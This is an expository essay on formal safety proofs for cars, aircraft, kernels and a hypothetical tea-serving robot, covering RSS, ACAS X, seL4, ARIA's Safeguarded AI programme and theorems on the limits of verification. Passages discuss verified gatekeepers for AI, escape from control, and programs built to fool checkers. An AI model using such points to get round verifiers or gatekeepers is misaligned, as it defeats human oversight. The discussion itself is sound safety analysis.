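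In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, to check the safety argument for driving in a lane. Their model allows any acceleration within the limits while the gap is safe, and requires braking when it isn't. The proof covers any driving program that follows these rules, so engineers can change how the car drives within them without redoing the proof.

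Strauss and Mitsch also modelled two cars approaching each other in one lane. Both cars need room to stop, and with the numbers above the safe distance is 131 metres if both brake at 4 m/s². The models for following and for oncoming traffic are separate, and both authors assume that a car changes gear only when it has stopped. They use the proof to generate a monitor that compares successive measurements and reports when the real cars have done something the model doesn't allow. It can alert the engineer that the car ahead has braked at 10 m/s², but only after the braking has started.

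### Advice for pilots

Large airliners carry a device called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace it. ACAS X looks up its advice in a very large table that a computer optimised in advance. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues published proofs of when following that advice is safe.

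The basic model describes two aircraft by the distance between them, their difference in height and their vertical speeds. "Safe" means that the other aircraft never comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. In the model, the horizontal closing speed stays constant and the other aircraft doesn't change its vertical speed. The pilot starts to follow the advice within a fixed time and accelerates at no less than a fixed rate.

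Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height, and the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates upward at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, reaching the climbing speed takes another 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet. Gaining the other 61 feet takes 2.4 seconds. The advice therefore has to come at least 10.6 seconds before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet.

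Jeannin and colleagues compared their theorem with the advice from a development version of ACAS X and found situations in which the two conflicted. A pilot who followed the advice in those situations could come too close to the other aircraft. Not every conflict is an error, because later advice may still correct the course, so the team extended its proofs to sequences of advice. Simulating encounters would have uncovered the real errors in such a large table only by luck.

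The weak assumption is that pilots follow the collision-avoidance system's advice. A proof that relies on it does not cover cases like the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people. The collision-avoidance system, TCAS, told one crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller.

### What a software proof leaves out

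An operating system's kernel controls which memory and devices each program may use. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in a small kernel called seL4 do exactly what its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the processor worked correctly.

DARPA's HACMS programme then put seL4 and other verified software into real vehicles and invited professional attackers to break in. Ammann recounts that the verified components withstood the attacks, even on a helicopter that can carry a crew. She adds that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and she hopes AI will change this.

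Attackers can still get around such a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row, so the memory can fail even when the code meets its specification.

The proof also doesn't cover the flight itself, because its model doesn't include wind, fuel or power lines. It can show that a hacked camera can't take over the rotor controls. On the tea robot, seL4 could stop a faulty music app from changing the speed of the wheels. That protection is useful, but the proof doesn't cover how the robot handles tea.

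Software is easier to prove safe than a car because it interacts mostly with a processor, which a manufacturer builds to match a written specification. There is no such specification for the children a car may encounter.

### Bounds that hold, and for how long

All the physical models above replace exact predictions with limits, as a sound over-approximation does. Suppose each state of a model stands for a set of real states. The model is a sound over-approximation if, whenever a real state x can turn into y and a model state A includes x, the model allows a step from A to some state B that includes y.

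Every real course of events then has a counterpart in the model, provided that the model also includes the real starting state. If no course in the model leads to a scald, no real course does either. But the model may include a scald that could never really happen.

The limits are more useful when they spread slowly. A car driving at 20 m/s, which can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², will be somewhere within a stretch of 2.5 metres after 0.7 seconds. Its momentum keeps it predictable for that long, which is about the time another car needs to react. In the same time, the child in the living room could run 3.5 metres in any direction, about far enough to reach any corner from the middle.

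Proofs about fast-changing surroundings therefore tend to cover only a short time, and the system needs a safe action to take when that time ends. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the usual arrangement. An advanced controller, which may be too complicated to verify, drives the car. A simple backup controller can only brake as RSS requires. A switch checks the gap against the formula, hands control to the backup when the gap is too small, and hands it back once the gap exceeds the minimum by some margin. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the switch, including that the switch acts early enough for the backup to keep the car safe.

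With this arrangement the verifier only needs to show repeatedly that the backup could still bring the car to a safe stop after the next moment, not that the advanced controller will drive well for an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI systems in general, in which a system is approved for a limited period and then shut down or switched to a safe mode unless a new check succeeds.

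Short periods help because measuring afresh at the start of each one keeps small prediction errors from adding up. They don't remove errors in the model, so splitting the 1,000 steps into a hundred periods of ten leaves the earlier guarantee at about 37 per cent.

A safe action also has to be available. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so the collision-avoidance system ACAS X has to find a safe path past the other aircraft.

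### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels, according to how much safety each would provide if someone built it successfully.

| Level | World model | What this could be for the tea robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the program | A robot trained on recordings of careful waiters |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A video model that predicts spills |
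| 2 | A learned system that produces causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models people wrote | A system that proposes explanations of spills and must take the textbook ones seriously |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | A reviewed model of how tea reaches people, and how often |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics | A tilt limit for the cup, derived from those laws |
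| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world | "The program never requests more than 0.5 m/s", whatever happens in the room |

Levels 0 and 5 both have no world model, Level 0 because nobody has written down the assumptions, and Level 5 because the specification is so limited that it needs no assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written models, like those engineers write for aircraft and car controllers, to reach Level 4 or 5. This seems high for RSS. The motion of the cars follows from physics, but regulators have to set the assumed limit on how hard other people's cars brake.

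A safety proof can combine strict models of a system's machinery with weaker models of the people around it, but the proof is then only as good as the weaker models. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they recommend using bounds on what people might do.

### The argument about harder cases

Some supporters of guaranteed safety have much more ambitious goals than keeping a distance, including protection against engineered viruses and AI systems that escape control. Since 2024, critics and supporters have argued about whether the method can achieve them.

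The first objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has an exact model of the physical world. Verified software helped land a rover on Mars, for example, but the proof covered only bugs in the code, not the landing. Supporters reply that a model can be right without being exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Similarly, the RSS proof assumes only that the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² or less. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. This is fair, but a written assumption can still be false, as the RSS one is when the car in front brakes at 10 m/s².

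The critics' second premise is that the dangers people worry about most are too complicated to model. To learn whether a new virus would harm people, they argue, researchers would have to simulate a human body, with its tens of trillions of cells, for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes of one exceptionally simple cell's life.

Supporters answer that a verifier could check something easier. A virus has to get into human cells, so the verifier could reject any DNA sequence encoding a protein that might help it do so. Because this check is an over-approximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is still well beyond current biology, and DNA can be dangerous without helping a virus enter cells, for instance if bacteria use it to make a toxin.

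Another answer is to leave biology out of the proof. A committee of experts draws up a list of approved sequences, and engineers prove only that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. This proof concerns software, locks and hardware, and it looks achievable. But it would not cover the committee's judgement about which sequences are harmless. The committee would also have to consider what people could make by joining approved sequences.

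The third premise is about data. Even a perfect model needs starting data, and nobody can measure a whole body or brain in enough detail. Supporters reply that only exact predictions need exact starting data, and that a range of starting values is enough to prove a bound. This works for two cars, where an error of ten centimetres in the measured gap stays ten centimetres, but it works badly for systems in which small differences grow. If an error doubles every second, one millimetre becomes about a metre in ten seconds, and the range soon includes every possible outcome.

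Some critics find none of these replies convincing. They complain that supporters justify the approach by citing powerful general-purpose AI but defend its feasibility with examples of narrow, well-understood systems. They don't believe that anyone can write a sound over-approximation of an open-ended setting that still rules anything out. They also ask why a system with a guarantee would need monitoring while it runs, and they want to see a working demonstration.

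Monitoring is needed because the guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks the conditions. The objection about scope is stronger, and leading supporters concede much of it. They accept that the method suits fields with solid science and no chaotic behaviour, such as power grids and supply chains, but fits poorly where the outcome depends on what individual people do. They don't expect it to make a chatbot safe, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify harm.

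People still disagree about how much such narrow guarantees would achieve in total. Supporters think that a great many of them, for critical software and infrastructure, could make society much harder to attack. They may be right, but they concede that the guarantees would not cover some cases, including a robot in a room with one particular child.

### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt at a demonstration has been ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple started and Ammann now directs. In early 2024, the plan was to use advanced AI in businesses and safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

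One of the early projects is about medicine supplies. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how supply chains work, according to ARIA's web page on the programme.

ARIA then cut the plan back twice. In November 2025 it dropped the second phase of the plan to train specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for modelling and proof.

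In 2026 ARIA also cancelled a planned second call for projects on physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end.

The stated reason is again the pace of AI progress, but the argument is different. The physical projects were meant to show a safer way of releasing powerful AI, as a verified service for one task instead of a general chatbot. That made sense as long as companies might hold back AI with dangerous uses, but ARIA concluded that they had not done so. Ammann's thesis gives a second reason, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology, and suggests a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first product.

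None of these reasons is that a proof about a physical system failed, so the move isn't evidence of whether such proofs can work. The second round of physical projects would have tested the idea further, but it will not take place as planned. The programme now focuses on the kind of system where a world model is easiest to write. Ammann still lists physical systems, including robots in human environments, as a later aim, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

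### Programs that no rulebook can clear

Several papers from 2026 prove that certain kinds of safety verification are impossible, regardless of resources, for a verifier that must judge every possible program.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays closed forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem. A gatekeeper that watches the program can catch it opening the safe, but cannot show by watching that it never will.

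Replacing Goldbach's conjecture with other computations gives a general theorem that no rulebook whose verdicts a machine can check will certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound rulebook does not certify. The program searches for the rulebook's certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook ever certified this program, the program would open the safe and the rulebook would be wrong. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies the program, so the program never opens the safe.

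Whether a program does something unsafe within a time limit is answerable, but for some programs a checker that is always right has to work for about as long as the limit. Such programs rarely arise by chance. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each one for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. The programs that take so long to check matter if someone writes programs to fool the checker.

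Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends results of this kind to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Limiting the hardware doesn't help if the verifier has to cover every possible finite machine. A verifier can in principle check a single fixed finite system, but this may take too long.

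Hasan (2026) draws too strong a conclusion in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that beyond some level of complexity, a verifier can't prove that a record both follows the rules and is that complex. He concludes that no verifier can approve all rule-following records above a given complexity. But the difficulty may lie entirely in proving the complexity. If the rule is that a robot must never move faster than 0.5 m/s, a program can check any finite record of its speeds by comparing each number with 0.5, however irregular the numbers are.

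These theorems don't rule out safety proofs for cars and aircraft, because an engineer only needs to write one controller that can be proved safe, not judge every possible controller. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can work in a similar way, using a checkable list that includes everything it must allow, excludes everything it must refuse, and omits some safe programs. The Linux kernel already screens small add-on programs this way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also accepts that restricted systems aren't necessarily hard to verify. But the theorems are a problem for a single verifier meant to handle whatever a general-purpose AI might write or become.

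They don't help establish whether the car ahead can brake at 8 or 10 m/s². All of them start with rules whose meaning is already given, whereas specifying the rules and their meaning is most of the work for the tea robot.

### A lid, a speed limit and a gate

The tea robot's engineer can use the same method, changing the task until the proof needs few concepts. Suppose the family wants its tea hot, which rules out a flask that stays locked until the tea has cooled. The robot instead carries a sturdy cup with a locking lid, drives no faster than 0.5 m/s, and keeps to a lane along the wall behind a gate. It sets off only when a sensor reports that the lane is empty.

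With the lid locked, sloshing no longer matters and the robot can brake harder. If it responds within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s², its stopping distance is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.15 metres

Ten times a second, a small verified program checks that at least 20 centimetres of the lane ahead is empty, which is enough for the robot to drive for another tenth of a second and then stop. At 2 m/s, the robot would need 1.2 metres. If less than 20 centimetres is empty, or if anything enters the lane, the backup controller stops the robot and keeps the lid locked.

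The speed limit also protects the cup. Hitting a wall at 0.5 m/s is about as hard on it as a fall of 1.3 centimetres. The worst the robot can do by itself is to drop the cup from its carrying height of 80 centimetres, so the engineer tests filled cups by dropping them from a metre. The proof then needs four axioms:

- Tea leaves the cup only if the lid opens or the cup breaks.
- The lid stays locked from the kitchen to a high shelf in the living room.
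- The lid and the cup survive any blow no harder than a fall of one metre.
- While the lane is empty, the cup receives no harder blow.

Together they entail that no tea leaves the cup while the lane is empty, and therefore that the tea scalds nobody. They don't contain the words "child", "play" or "harm", so the verifier doesn't need to know about children, although the engineer did in order to think of the gate.

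If a child climbs the gate, the robot stops, and the lid still holds against pulling and ordinary knocks. But a cup dropped from one metre in the test lands at 4.4 m/s, and the child in the earlier calculations may run at 5 m/s. A collision at full speed could be worse than anything in the test, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The engineer can test the cups from a greater height or build a better gate.

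The proof still assumes that the cup is as strong after 200 washes as the ones in the test, that its outside stays cool enough to touch, and that the sensor notices a child who is already lying in the lane when the gate closes. Somebody who receives the proof also needs good reason to believe that it is about the robot in front of them, which Ammann lists among the unsolved problems. For example, a repair shop that fits a gripper with a higher carrying height changes the fourth axiom even if the software stays the same.

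The guarantee also stops applying once the cup is on the shelf. An adult could then take the cup down, unlock the lid, drink some of the tea and put the rest on the low table, next to the child.
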